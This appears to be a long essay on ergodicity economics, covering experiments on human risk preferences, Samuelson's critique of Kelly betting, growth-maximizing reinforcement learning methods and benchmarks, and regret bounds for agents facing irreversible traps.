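A similar barrier appears in Peters and Adamou's example of exponential utility. This utility function has a lower bound, and wealth falls without limit in any history that reaches it. When they calculate the distribution of wealth, they keep only the histories that stay above the bound. With their parameters, about 7% of histories would eventually reach it, and these matter most for an agent that can be trapped.

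### Two experiments in Copenhagen

Ergodicity economics also predicts that people's apparent utility functions will change when the dynamics of their wealth change. Two experiments in Copenhagen tested this. Their results are evidence about how people choose, not how a person or a machine ought to choose.

Both experiments describe each participant's choices with a number, η, that measures risk aversion. An η of 0 corresponds to linear utility and 1 to logarithmic utility. People who maximize growth should have an η of 0 under additive dynamics and 1 under multiplicative dynamics. People with a fixed utility function should have the same η under both.

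Meder, Rabe and colleagues (2021), in *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans*, tested 18 people in a brain scanner on two days. Participants began each day with 1,000 Danish kroner, about $155, and learned how nine pictures affected their balance. On the additive day, each picture added or removed a fixed sum of up to 428 kroner. On the multiplicative day, each picture multiplied the balance by a fixed factor between about one half and two. The researchers did not tell participants about this difference.

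Participants then made 312 choices a day between two gambles, each a fair coin toss between two pictures. They did not see the results. At the end of each day, the researchers applied ten randomly chosen outcomes to the balance and paid it out, up to 2,000 kroner.

The estimated η was close to the predicted value in both conditions and rose by 1.00 on average. The growth model also described the choices better than a fixed utility function or prospect theory, a psychological theory in which losses weigh more than equal gains. But results were mixed in the most direct test, the 25 choices each day in which linear and logarithmic utility favoured different gambles. Participants chose the logarithmic option 72% of the time on the multiplicative day, as predicted, but 49% of the time on the additive day, when they showed no clear preference for the linear option.

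Critics questioned the early evidence, including Doctor, Wakker and Wang in *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem* (2020). *Ergodicity transformations predict human decision-making under risk* (Skjold, Steinkamp and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the objections to the design. Participants may have been more uncertain about outcomes in one condition than in the other, and may have expected different amounts of wealth. The original researchers had also kept balances between 0 and 5,000 kroner during the learning phase, which mostly removed large gains in the multiplicative condition and large losses in the additive one. In a separate experiment, *The influence of ergodicity on risk affinity of timed and non-timed respondents* (Vanhoyweghen, Verbeken and colleagues, 2022) found more risk aversion under multiplicative dynamics only when participants had to decide quickly.

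Skjold and colleagues designed a larger experiment to address these objections and registered their analysis before collecting data. Participants could see their balance at all times, and each choice changed it immediately. They also removed the limits on balances in the learning phase and paid participants in proportion to their final balance. They recruited 68 people and excluded ten, eight of them for not learning the pictures well enough.

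| | Meder and colleagues | Skjold and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants analysed | 18 | 58 |
| Choices per condition | 312 | 160 |
| Results of choices | Hidden | Shown immediately |
| Estimated η, additive (prediction: 0) | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Estimated η, multiplicative (prediction: 1) | 1.15 | 1.06 |
| Participants whose η rose | 18 | 58 |

In the larger experiment, the 95% range for η was −0.08 to 0.27 in the additive condition and 0.66 to 1.46 in the multiplicative one. Skjold and colleagues measured the strength of evidence with a Bayes factor, which is how many times more probable the data are under one hypothesis than under another. They had planned to stop collecting data once this factor passed 10, with at least 50 participants. For the hypothesis that η is higher under multiplicative dynamics, it exceeded 10^43. This probably overstates the certainty, because the test used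 individual estimates that the statistical model had already pulled towards the group average. Still, η was higher in the multiplicative condition for every participant, which is hard to reconcile with a fixed utility function of the balance in the game.

Participants still differed in how cautious they were, and those who were more cautious in one condition tended to be more cautious in the other, with a correlation of 0.44. The two studies are not fully independent, since Oliver Hulme worked on both and Peters is an author of the second.

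Neither experiment shows how people behave when they face ruin. In the 2026 study, even the worst picture in the multiplicative condition left participants with 43% of their balance. In the additive condition, a balance could in principle fall below zero, but the researchers excluded choices that could lead to this because their utility functions cannot represent negative wealth. Participants in both studies could lose only money the researchers had given them.

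## The expected-utility reply: growth is one preference among many

The Copenhagen experiments studied how people choose. Peters and Gell-Mann also argue that some ways of choosing are wrong, writing that maximizing the expected value of a non-ergodic quantity "cannot be considered rational for an individual". If they are right, anyone whose wealth compounds should bet as Kelly advised, whatever they want the money for. Samuelson had criticized a similar idea decades earlier, and his argument is still the most serious objection to treating growth as a rule for everyone.

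### Almost always ahead, but with lower expected utility

In *The "Fallacy" of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences* (1971, reprinted 2011), Samuelson accepts that a bettor who maximizes growth is "virtually certain" to finish a long series of bets ahead of someone with a different strategy. But he denies that this makes the growth strategy best, however long the series.

Take the even-money bet with a 0.6 chance of winning, for which the Kelly stake is 20% of wealth. Suppose a bettor's utility is √W, the square root of wealth, so that four times as much money is twice as good. If this bettor stakes a fraction f, one bet multiplies expected utility by

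0.6 × √(1 + f) + 0.4 × √(1 − f).

The slope of this expression is zero when (1 − f)/(1 + f) = 4/9, which gives f = 5/13, or about 38%. At that stake, each bet multiplies expected utility by 1.0198.

The best stake does not depend on the number of bets. When one bet remains, the best stake is 5/13 of wealth, whatever that wealth is. When two remain, the last will multiply expected utility by 1.0198 whatever happens in the first, so the best first stake is also 5/13. The same reasoning applies to a series of any length. A bettor with this utility function should therefore always stake 38%, although wealth then grows by only 0.1% per bet in the long run, compared with 2.0% at the Kelly stake.

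If both bettors play the same games, the Kelly bettor has an 82% chance of being ahead after 100 bets and a 99.9% chance after 1,000. But the other bettor's expected √W is 1.6 times the Kelly bettor's after 100 bets and 108 times after 1,000.

Rare outcomes explain the difference. At a 38% stake, more than half of the expected utility after 100 bets comes from runs with at least 69 wins, which have a 4% probability. A bettor who starts with $100 and wins exactly 69 times ends with about $164,000, while a Kelly bettor with the same results ends with about $29,000. For someone with square-root utility, these large gains outweigh doing worse than the Kelly bettor in many other runs.

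A more cautious person bets less than the Kelly stake. With a utility of −1/W, the best stake is about 10%. At the Kelly stake, the expected value of 1/W never changes, because 0.6/1.2 + 0.4/0.8 = 1. This person therefore values a thousand Kelly bets the same as no bets. The table compares four bettors who start with $100 and make 100 bets.

| Utility | Best stake | Long-run growth per bet | Median wealth | Expected wealth | Chance of ending with under $10 |
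|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 100% | Total loss | $0 | $8.3 billion | Almost 100% |
| √W | 38% | 0.1% | $111 | $165,000 | 30% |
| log W | 20% | 2.0% | $749 | $5,050 | 2% |
| −1/W | 10% | 1.5% | $455 | $739 | 0.01% |

In letters to Ziemba, Samuelson made the same point with three investors: Tom has a utility of √W, Dick of log W and Harriet of −1/W. They can hold cash or a stock that turns each dollar into either $4 or 25 cents, with equal probability. Tom puts all his money into the stock, Dick puts in half and Harriet two-ninths. If Tom and Harriet copied Dick, each would lose the equivalent, by their own utility function, of 10% of their wealth in every period, and the loss would compound over time.

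Samuelson's result depends on utility keeping the same shape at extreme levels of wealth. After 1,000 bets at a 38% stake, more than half of the expected utility comes from runs with at least 692 wins. Such runs have a probability of about one in a billion and would turn $100 into more than 10^34 dollars, which nobody could pay. People presumably stop caring about additional money long before that.

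Samuelson also considers the case where utility has an upper limit and is finite at zero wealth. The Kelly stake can then be the best fixed stake, but many nearby stakes eventually do just as well, and the best overall strategy changes with wealth. Consider someone who needs $10,000 and has no use for more. Any fixed stake between zero and about 39% gives wealth a positive growth rate, so each almost guarantees reaching $10,000 after enough bets. But this person should stop betting once they have $10,000, while a Kelly bettor would continue.

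### Is the aim final wealth or fast growth?

Ziemba concedes nearly all of this. He agrees that Kelly betting maximizes expected utility only when utility is logarithmic, and says its proponents never claimed otherwise. He also agrees that no number of favourable bets guarantees a good result. He thinks Samuelson's objections make the theory more precise without reducing its practical value, and he recommends smaller stakes for people who want more security.

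Ziemba also quotes the economist Harry Markowitz, who identified what the two sides disagree about. If a person's utility depends on final wealth and keeps the same form as the game gets longer, the Kelly strategy may never come close to the best achievable expected utility, but if it depends on the achieved rate of growth, Kelly is best in the limit. Samuelson calls judging by growth rate arbitrary. It is unusual, since an investor who cares only about the rate is indifferent between 5% a year on $100 and 5% a year on $1 million.

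Peters also warns that people can use an arbitrary utility function, such as the square root, to justify reckless behaviour, and that it ignores limits imposed by the irreversibility of time. In the table, a bettor who stakes 38% has a 30% chance of losing more than nine-tenths of their money within 100 favourable bets, which gives his warning some force. But the expected utility calculation includes those losses. A person who understands the odds and still prefers the larger chance of a fortune has unusual tastes, but has not made a mistake about time.

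### The argument from medians

Some defenders of Kelly betting say that it does not need logarithmic utility, because over a long series of bets it gives close to the highest possible median wealth. If one strategy has a higher median wealth W than another, it also has a higher median of √W, of log W and of any other utility function that increases with wealth. People with very different utility functions could therefore agree on Kelly if they all cared about the median. The same is true of any other fixed quantile, such as the level of wealth that 98% of bettors exceed.

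Quantiles are a poor guide to risk. Someone who looks only at the median ignores how bad the worst 49% of outcomes are. Someone who looks only at the 2nd percentile ignores everything above it. If every available option carries an unavoidable 10% chance of total loss, that person will rate them all equally bad, even if one is far better the other 90% of the time.

Every expected-utility maximizer who likes money would choose Kelly betting if it gave a better result at every quantile, but it never does. In the bet with p = 0.6, the Kelly stake leads to more wealth than the 38% stake if the bettor wins less than 64.7% of the time. This covers the lower 82% of outcomes after 100 bets and the lower 99.9% after 1,000. After enough bets, the Kelly bettor is ahead at any particular quantile, but never at all quantiles at once. The highest outcomes, where the 38% stake does better, matter most to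 someone with square-root utility.

The prospect of more betting never makes the square-root bettor more cautious, because the value of having W dollars is still proportional to √W at every bet before the last. This bettor is a counterexample to the related argument that repetition eventually pushes everyone towards logarithmic utility because even people with other tastes need money for later bets.

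At least one good reason for Kelly betting does not depend on logarithmic utility. In a long contest, it serves almost exactly the goal of a person who mainly wants to end up richer than a rival. Otherwise, many people who find the rule sensible probably do so because their attitude to money is closer to logarithmic than to linear.

### Does expected utility assume ergodicity?

Peters accuses expected utility theory of tacitly assuming that an expected value reflects what happens over time. Doctor and colleagues reply that the theory makes no assumption about time. It ranks probability distributions, and it applies equally to a decision one person makes once. Peters objects that he will never enjoy the average experience of his copies in parallel universes. But expected utility can be a useful way to rank gambles even if nobody receives it, just as the mean roll of a die is 3.5 even though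 nobody can roll a 3.5.

The theory's usual justification comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who showed in the 1940s that a person whose preferences meet a few conditions chooses as if maximizing the expected value of some utility function. The person must be able to compare any two gambles, and their preferences must not be circular. Mixing both gambles with the same chance of a third outcome must not reverse the preference between them. The last condition is continuity, which logarithmic utility violates when wealth can be zero. None of these conditions concerns repetition or averages over time.

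This answers the accusation, but it leaves the theory with little advice to give, because the conditions do not specify which utility function to have. Peters and Gell-Mann consider it circular to explain choices by a utility function that economists have inferred from choices, and they count it as an advantage that their own rule comes from the dynamics of wealth. That advantage is real when the dynamics are known and the person wants growth, but it does not imply that everyone should want growth. *Expected Growth Criterion* (Lawson, 2022) sets out the conditions that a person's preferences must meet to amount to maximizing time-average growth. Stated this way, growth is a preference that some people have and others lack.

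Doctor and colleagues also give an example in which almost everyone would reject the growth rule. A person with $10,000 must choose between two processes that last three rounds. Process A divides wealth by 1,000 in every round, so the person is certain to end with a thousandth of a cent. Process B multiplies wealth by 10 in each round with probability 0.9999, and otherwise multiplies it by 10^−200,000, which leaves essentially nothing. Process B gives the person a 99.97% chance of ending with $10 million.

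A has the higher growth rate. With logarithms to base 10, A changes log wealth by −3 per round. For B the expected change is 0.9999 × 1 − 0.0001 × 200,000, or about −19. In an endless game B is worse, because the disaster is certain to happen eventually. But it takes about 6,900 rounds for the disaster to become more likely than not, and the person in the example faces only three.

Peters replied to the economists in the same journal, *Nature Physics*, with *Reply to: Economists’ views on the ergodicity problem* (2020). The earlier objection he and Gell-Mann made to one-off gambles is a reasonable warning about many financial decisions, but it does not justify the growth rule in this example, which ends after a known number of rounds.

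### Spending money, and testing the theory

Doctor and colleagues see a more fundamental problem in the fact that most people want money in order to spend it. People want to avoid a severe temporary fall in income and may want to spend more while raising children. A growth rate cannot represent these aims. Spending a fixed share of wealth each year always lowers the growth rate, so a person who cares only about growth would save as much as possible and never enjoy the money.

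Toda (2023), in *‘Ergodicity Economics’ is Pseudoscience*, challenges ergodicity economics with an example. An investor lives through youth, middle age and retirement, earns an income in each period, and must decide how much to spend and how much to invest in a risky asset. Standard economic theory gives an answer, given the investor's preferences and income and the asset's returns. Toda argues that ergodicity economics gives none, and that it makes too few testable claims to count as science.

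He does identify one problem that both theories can solve. An investor divides their money between a safe asset with return r and a risky one with mean return μ and variance σ², and cares only about wealth at the end. Maximizing growth means putting a share (μ − r)/σ² in the risky asset. For the utility functions that economists use most often, maximizing expected utility gives

(μ − r)/(γ × σ²),

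where γ measures the investor's aversion to risk. The growth rule is the special case γ = 1. Suppose shares return 6% a year more than cash, with a standard deviation of 20%. The growth rule then recommends holding 150% of one's wealth in shares, partly with borrowed money. An investor with γ = 2 should hold 75%, and one with γ = 3 should hold 50%.

Toda goes too far in calling the programme untestable. The portfolio formula is a prediction, as he acknowledges, and the Copenhagen researchers specified how much risk aversion they expected under each kind of dynamics. Their larger experiment also appeared after his paper. His point about spending is stronger. Peters and Adamou have extended the method to many ways in which wealth can change, but the extended method still does not tell a person when to spend that wealth.

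Doctor and colleagues also point out that Meder and colleagues, in the first Copenhagen experiment, estimated a utility function as if participants received their new balance after every choice, when they received only a final payment. Expected utility theory applies to that final payment, so the results are weaker evidence that the participants' underlying preferences changed. The same objection partly applies to the later experiment, whose participants presumably also cared about the money they would take home.

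### Certain growth and uncertain wealth

Ford and Kay (2023), in *The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, describe ergodicity economics as traditional growth maximization with "a new metaphysical justification". They argue that growth maximization is always incompatible with expected utility theory, and that no general theory of decisions under uncertainty can leave out psychology. Although Toda's formula gives the same portfolio for growth and for logarithmic utility, the two criteria can disagree. A Kelly bettor who burns half their money before the first bet has the same growth rate over an infinite series of bets as one who keeps it all, but lower expected logarithmic utility.

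In *Reply to "The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty"* (2023), Hulme, Vanhoyweghen and colleagues, including Peters, say that this criticism rests on a misunderstanding. They take Ford and Kay to believe that the theory works only where no measurable uncertainty remains, and so avoids the real problem. They answer that uncertainty is large where their model operates, and they point to laboratory experiments in which the two theories made different predictions and theirs did better.

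The bet with p = 0.6 offers support for both sides. After 10,000 bets at the Kelly stake, the average growth rate is 2.0% per bet with a standard deviation of only 0.2 percentage points. With more bets, this uncertainty shrinks towards zero, but uncertainty about wealth grows. A result one standard deviation above average means about 400 million times as much money as an average result. The bet therefore carries almost no risk for a person who cares about the growth rate but enormous risk for one who cares about wealth, which is the distinction Markowitz drew.

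Ford and Kay (2024) maintain in *Rejoinder on Ergodicity Economics* that their criticism remains unanswered. They are largely right on the question of what people should do, which the experiments cannot settle.

Samuelson's argument and the three-round example therefore show that growth is not a universal norm. Both involve people who understand the odds, have consistent preferences and would do worse by their own standards if they followed the growth rule. Growth is also not a complete guide to personal finance, because people need to spend money. The other objections matter less. Someone who wants their wealth to grow as fast as possible, and who can reinvest it many times, still has reason to follow the growth rule even if the theory's justification is metaphysical or its first experiment was flawed.

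Many critics accept this more modest position. *Are economists getting choice theory all wrong because of ergodicity?* proposes restating the theory as a claim about how people should choose if they want to maximize a growth rate. *A resource theory of gambling* (2025) likewise says that nobody in the old dispute over Kelly doubted the mathematics, and that the disagreement was about whether the rule suits all investors. Samuelson himself wrote in *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big* (1979, reprinted 2011) that the growth bettor will almost surely "beat me who acts to meet my own tastes for risk".

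### How long is the long run?

Even a person who wants growth has to ask how soon it will show. The continuous model used earlier for falls in wealth gives an estimate. Let K be the investment's mean yearly return above cash divided by its standard deviation. If a rival stakes c times as much as a Kelly investor, the Kelly investor's average lead in log wealth after T years is K² × (1 − c)² × T/2, with a standard deviation of K × |1 − c| × √T.

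The average lead grows in proportion to time and its standard deviation only with the square root of time, so skill at choosing the stake eventually outweighs luck. The Kelly investor is ahead with 95% probability once the average lead reaches 1.645 standard deviations, which happens after

T = 10.8/[K² × (1 − c)²] years.

The same formula works for repeated bets if K is measured per bet.

| | Ahead of someone who stakes nothing | Ahead of someone at half Kelly |
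|---|---|---|
| Even-money bet, p = 0.6 | 260 bets | 1,050 bets |
| Even-money bet, p = 0.51 | 27,000 bets | 108,000 bets |
| Shares that return 6% more than cash, standard deviation 20% | 120 years | 480 years |

Halving K makes the wait four times as long. *On the Extensive Number of Plays to Achieve Superior Performance* (1993) similarly finds that a growth strategy can become almost sure to win within a moderate number of plays when risk is low, but can take very long in risky situations, such as many business ventures and undiversified speculative investments. Ziemba's lottery player would need to play for millions of years to have a high probability of a large gain.

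The investor in shares has perhaps 40 years to invest. Over that period, someone who follows the growth rule and holds 150% of their wealth in shares has an 83% chance of finishing ahead of someone who holds only cash, and a 68% chance of finishing ahead of someone who holds 75% in shares.

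## Reinforcement learning that maximizes growth along one trajectory

Samuelson's objection rests on people's tastes for risk. A machine has no such tastes until somebody gives it an objective, so its designers can choose growth. In *Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments* (2023), Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, including Peters, count this in favour of the ergodicity approach, which they say does not need psychology and so also applies to "inanimate optimizers such as machines devoid of a psyche".

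They want to maximize growth because a deployed agent lives through only one history. Suppose a self-driving car learns a policy that makes it arrive very fast on half of its journeys and crash on the other half. The average return over many journeys might be high, but that doesn't help a passenger who takes only one of them.

### Ergodic rewards

In their 2026 tutorial, Baumann and colleagues define the property that such a car lacks. Let r(t) be the reward at step t under a fixed policy. The rewards are ergodic if, for every step t and with probability one,

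E[r(t)] = the limit of [r(1) + r(2) + … + r(T)]/T as T grows.

The left side is the ensemble average and the right side is the time average. Few processes meet this condition from the first step, so the tutorial also defines *asymptotic* ergodicity, which only requires the left side to approach the right side as t grows.

A Markov decision process can have ergodic rewards without being ergodic itself. An agent that stays in its starting state forever and earns 1 point per step has ergodic rewards, although it can never reach any other state. The 2023 paper also gives a mistaken example of the reverse, in which an agent moves at random between two states, earning +1 in one and −1 in the other. These rewards are ergodic, because their average over time tends to zero, which is also the expected reward. Baumann and colleagues say they are not ergodic because the variance of their sum grows without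 limit, but the definition divides that sum by the number of steps.

The coin game fails the definition. If the player stakes everything, the expected reward grows every round, while the average reward along a single history tends to zero.

Average-reward reinforcement learning maximizes the mean reward per step over an endless run. This seems to suit the problem, but the method takes the expected value before letting time go to infinity. A player who starts with $100 and stakes a fraction F of their wealth in every round has an expected wealth of $100 × (1 + 0.05F)^T after T rounds. Dividing the expected gain by T does not change which stake is best, so staking everything is still optimal under this objective at any horizon.

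Reversing the order of the two steps would not be enough either. Any stake between 0 and 50% makes wealth grow exponentially in the long run, so the average gain in dollars per round tends to infinity whether the stake is 10% or 25%. To tell the two stakes apart, the agent has to measure growth in the logarithm of wealth.

### Learning the transformation from data

Baumann and colleagues first tested whether a standard algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), fails at the coin game. PPO shifts a policy in small steps towards actions with better results than expected. The agent chose its stake in each round. After 100,000 training episodes, the researchers ran the resulting policy 100 times for 1,000 rounds, starting each run with $100. They then repeated the experiment with two other rewards.

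| Reward during training | Median final wealth | Mean final wealth |
|---|---|---|
| Change in wealth | $0.00025 | $115 |
| Change in the logarithm of wealth | $5,645 | $15,883 |
| Change in a transformation learned from data | $17,517 | $956,884 |

With the ordinary reward, the median agent finished with a fortieth of a cent. When the researchers ran the same policy a million times, its mean rose to about $48,000 because the larger sample included more of the rare, enormous wins. PPO had learned a policy with a high expected value, as intended, but almost every agent that followed it lost its money.

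The other two agents did far better but did not reach the optimum. A constant stake of 25%, the Kelly stake for this game, gives a median of about $50,000. The agent trained on logarithms got results close to those of a constant 10% stake, which gives a median of $5,400 and a mean of $14,700. This suggests that the agent bet too little. The logarithm is exactly the right transformation for this game, so the learned transformation's higher score does not make it better. Results varied between training runs, and some agents got stuck at a stake of zero.

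The learned transformation matters because designers often don't know how an agent's rewards behave. To find it, the agent first plays and records its return, the running total of its rewards. In the coin game, this is its wealth. For every step, the method plots the logarithm of the squared change in return against the current return and draws a smooth curve through the points. The curve gives the typical size s(u) of a change when the return is u. The transformation is then

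h(x) = the integral of 1/s(u) from 0 to x,

or from some positive starting point if the integral from 0 is infinite. The agent trains on the changes in h instead of the original rewards.

When the player stakes everything in the coin game, a wealth of u changes by 0.5u or −0.4u. The average logarithm of the squared change is log(0.2u²), so s(u) is proportional to u and h is the logarithm, as in Peters and Adamou's derivation for known dynamics. The new method makes the changes similar in size but does not ensure that they are independent or have a constant average. Baumann and colleagues accept this as an approximation.

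They also tested the method on two standard control problems, using REINFORCE, a simple algorithm that updates its policy after each complete episode. In cart-pole, a cart moves left and right to balance a pole, and the episode ends if the pole falls. They trained agents for 100 steps per episode, then tested them for 200 steps with a pole twice as long. The transformed version came slightly closer to the maximum of 200 points than standard REINFORCE did. In reacher, a robot arm must move its tip to a target. When they lengthened one link of the arm by half for the test, the transformed version still performed well, while standard REINFORCE scored close to the minimum. Each comparison covers five runs.

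The cart-pole result is hard to attribute to ergodicity. The agent earns one point per step, so its return grows at a constant rate while the pole stays up. The formula for h then gives a straight line, which only rescales the rewards. The reacher result is more impressive. It shows that a policy can cope with a different arm, but not that the policy avoids irreversible losses.

Baumann and colleagues also tried the exponential transformation, which is common in risk-sensitive reinforcement learning, an older field that penalizes uncertain returns. They show that it suits returns whose growth slows over time, as when a robot arm makes fast progress at first and then small corrections. But returns in the coin game compound, and agents trained with the cautious form of the transformation always learned to bet nothing.

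### Mixing growth with expected return

Learning a transformation requires a whole sequence of returns before the agent can update its policy. Sheng and Baumann (2025), in *Beyond expected value*, avoid this by adding an estimate of growth to the usual objective. Their agent maximizes

(1 − λ) × expected return + λ × growth rate,

where λ is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses.

After every N steps, the agent updates its estimates of how good each action is. It adds up the rewards from those steps, takes the Nth root of the total's absolute value and restores the original sign. It then mixes this number with the ordinary discounted reward. With N = 2, a total of 9 becomes 3 and a total of −100 becomes −10.

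Sheng and Baumann call the estimate a modified geometric mean. They show that an ordinary geometric mean measures the growth rate correctly when returns compound, but it cannot handle negative numbers. Their version can, but it lacks a property that makes logarithms useful against ruin, which is that a large loss counts for more than an equal gain. The modified mean treats gains and losses symmetrically and shrinks large totals of either kind, so a severe penalty counts for less relative to small ones.

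They compared the method with the same algorithm at λ = 0, which maximizes only expected return. In lunar lander, where a spacecraft has to land safely, they used N = 2, and every value of λ above zero improved the results. In cart-pole, where the agent gets +1 for each step the pole stays up and −1 when it falls, they used N = 5, and most values of λ raised the median. They chart these results over 100 episodes for each λ and say that the mean improved too.

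It is not clear why the method helped in cart-pole. Five good steps add up to 5, and four good steps followed by a fall add up to 3. After the fifth root, these totals become 1.38 and 1.25, so the growth term penalizes the fall less within that window. In the coin game, which has the compounding that the theory describes, the tutorial reports that an agent with λ = 1 learned a winning strategy.

The theory also excludes traps. Sheng and Baumann assume that the agent can get from any state to any other, which rules out absorbing states. They also assume that an ergodicity transformation exists, but there is none for gambler's ruin.

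### Repeating the choice during training

In *Model-Agnostic Solutions for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Non-Ergodic Contexts*, Verbruggen, Vanhoyweghen and Ginis (2026) leave the reward and the objective unchanged. They make the agent face the same choice several times within an episode, carrying its wealth forward each time, so that it experiences compounding.

In their first test, a safe action multiplies wealth by 1.2. A risky action halves wealth with probability p and otherwise doubles it. The risky action has the higher expected value if p is below 53%, but the higher growth rate only if p is below 37%. At p = 45%, the risky action raises expected wealth by 32.5% a round, but wealth along one trajectory grows by only about 7% a round in the long run, compared with 20% for the safe action.

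The researchers trained 40 agents at each value of p, using a small neural network that estimates the value of each action. Agents that made one choice per episode switched to the safe action near p = 53%. With more choices per episode, the switch moved towards 37%.

The second test let the agent choose what fraction of its wealth to invest. Invested money triples with probability p and otherwise shrinks to a fifth of its value. An agent that maximizes expected wealth should invest everything once p exceeds 29%. The Kelly stake rises gradually with p and is 37.5% of wealth at p = 50%. The agent picked one fraction, which the simulation applied for 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 rounds, and its reward was the total gain in wealth. Agents learned to invest all or nothing when there was one round, but their stakes moved close to Kelly's when there were more.

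This result is surprising because investing everything still maximizes expected wealth after 20 rounds. At p = 50%, that policy multiplies expected wealth by about 12,000, but 87% of this comes from episodes with at least 18 wins, which happen about once in every 5,000 episodes. Verbruggen and colleagues explain that typical outcomes dominate what the agent experiences. So the agent finds the Kelly stake because it estimates its own objective badly. A learner that gave these rare episodes their full weight would go back to investing everything.

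PPO's failure in the coin game shows that this can happen. Baumann and colleagues attribute the failure to a few very high returns during training, which led the agent to overvalue risky stakes. Repetition alone is therefore less reliable than a logarithmic reward for producing growth.

### Compounding and absorbing states in the tests

The tutorial lists absorbing states among the causes of non-ergodic rewards, alongside compounding and changing environments. Its delivery robot is an example. The experiments cover absorbing states much less thoroughly than compounding.

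| Method | Test | Do gains and losses compound? | Can a failure end the episode? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned transformation | Coin game | Yes | No |
| Learned transformation | Cart-pole | No | Yes |
| Learned transformation | Reacher | No | No |
| Modified geometric mean | Coin game | Yes | No |
| Modified geometric mean | Cart-pole, lunar lander | No | Yes |
| Repeated choice | Safe or risky action | Yes | No |
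| Repeated choice | Investment | Yes | No |

None of these tests combines compounding with a loss that ends play. The clearest successes come from games in which wealth can shrink but never reach zero. In cart-pole and lunar lander, an agent that fails starts again in the next episode, so it can learn from thousands of falls and crashes.

In their tutorial, Baumann and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Researchers have tried the three methods only in simple environments. The learned transformation depends only on the return, although in a complex environment it should probably also vary with the agent's state and actions. The geometric-mean method handles only a limited set of discrete actions and requires the designer to tune extra settings. The repetition method has to learn how states change over time, which is difficult in complex environments. There is no established way to measure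 how far a problem is from being ergodic.

### Growth objectives for language models

Later in 2026, Grady, Parker and colleagues at the company General Reasoning applied growth objectives to much larger systems. In *KellyBench*, they gave language models a bankroll and told them to maximize its long-term growth by betting on the 2023–24 English Premier League football season. They scored each model by the change in the logarithm of its wealth, and a model could lose everything.

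Five models, since superseded, played the season five times each. All five lost money on average, with losses ranging from 8% for GPT-5.4 to 90% for Kimi K2.5, and six of the 25 runs ended in ruin. In seven runs, the model wrote code to calculate Kelly stakes but never used it when placing bets. The models lost mainly because they predicted matches less accurately than the bookmakers. A Kelly bettor's wealth grows only if their probabilities are closer to the truth than those in the odds, and the bookmakers' margin of about 5% made growth harder. The right stake for a bettor without an advantage is zero. In one run, GPT-5.4 reached this conclusion and switched to penny bets rather than none, because the rules required at least one bet per matchday.

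KellyBench tested existing models. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) used a growth objective to train a language model with 120 billion parameters. The model makes 16 attempts at each task, and training reinforces those that do better than the group. With a logarithmic reward, a single attempt that ends in ruin would score minus infinity and make the update impossible to compute.

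For their long-horizon trading environments, Zarov and colleagues therefore use a method they call Generalised Kelly Policy Optimisation. If X is an attempt's final wealth divided by its starting wealth, its score is

(1/β) × [X^β/(group mean of X^β) − 1].

As β approaches zero, this becomes the Kelly score, the attempt's log growth minus the group's average. At β = 1, it rewards expected wealth. The researchers chose β = 0.2582, which gives a ruined attempt a score of −3.87 before they rescale all scores by a common factor. The resulting ranking of attempts is close to Kelly's, with a correlation of 0.96, compared with 0.82 for GRPO, a common training method that ignores compounding. This similarity doesn't show that the model trades better. The researchers plan a separate report on the method.

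The limit on the penalty also changes how the agent should treat ruin. With large groups, this training maximizes the expected value of wealth to the power 0.2582, a utility function between the logarithm and Samuelson's square root. In the continuous model used earlier for falls in wealth, the best stake under this utility is about 1.35 times Kelly's. Unlike the logarithm, this utility is finite at zero wealth, so an agent that fully optimized it would accept a 16% chance of losing everything for an 84% chance of doubling its wealth, which a Kelly bettor would refuse.

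## Learning theory: no objective reveals an unknown trap

A Kelly bettor refuses a bet with a 16% chance of losing everything because the bettor knows about that risk. An agent with the same objective can still enter a trap it doesn't know about. Learning theorists, who study what any algorithm can achieve with a given kind of information, therefore see traps mainly as a problem of knowledge. If they are right, changing what an agent maximizes can't solve that problem.

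### Assuming that mistakes can be undone

*Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Jaksch, Ortner and Auer, 2010) gives a well-known guarantee for learners in unknown environments. The guarantee depends on the environment's *diameter* D, which is the average number of steps the fastest policy needs to get from one state to another, for the pair of states where that average is largest. Environments with a finite diameter are called *communicating*.

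Their algorithm, UCRL2, considers every environment that fits its observations so far, picks the one that promises the highest average reward and follows the best policy for it. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and there are S states and A actions, then with probability 1 − δ its regret after T steps is at most

34 × D × S × √(A × T × log(T/δ)).

This bound grows more slowly than T. It includes the diameter D because a bad action may take the learner to a poor part of the environment, and getting back can take D steps. Jaksch and colleagues write that a finite diameter "seems necessary" for interesting bounds. In an environment with a trap, D is infinite and the bound is useless.

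UCRL2 is optimistic by design. If an untried action might lead to high rewards, the learner tries it, and loses only a limited amount of reward if the action disappoints. Liaw and Plaut (2025) point out in *Learning When Not to Learn* that such optimism relies on later gains to make up for early mistakes.

The assumption is still common. *Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes* (2025) calls it "fairly standard", and *Transfer in Reinforcement Learning via Regret Bounds for Learning Agents* (2022) explicitly assumes that the agent can always recover from a single wrong action. In bandit problems, where actions do not affect later choices, bounded rewards also make a single wrong action recoverable, unless losses are deducted from a limited budget.

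Other guarantees assume that someone resets the agent after each episode. As Kosoy observes, this makes fatal mistakes acceptable during training, and some of these algorithms eventually enter every trap they encounter. This is harmless when the agent controls a simulated lunar lander, but an agent that crashes a real spacecraft may not get another attempt.

### Two doors

Suppose an agent stands in a hall with two doors and cannot come back through either. It earns nothing in the hall. Behind one door it earns 1 per step forever, and behind the other it earns 0 forever. The left door leads to the reward in environment A, and the right door does in environment B. Kosoy uses a similar pair of environments, and Plaut and colleagues call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem.

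Until the agent opens a door, its observations are the same in both environments, so it must behave the same way in both. Suppose it opens a door immediately and chooses the left one with probability p. Over T steps, its expected regret is

(1 − p) × T in environment A, and p × T in environment B.

The two regrets add up to T, so at least one of them is T/2 or more. The agent's best strategy is to toss a fair coin. If it first waits in the hall for k steps, the two regrets add up to T + k, which is worse. The agent learns which environment it is in when it opens a door, but by then the information is useless.

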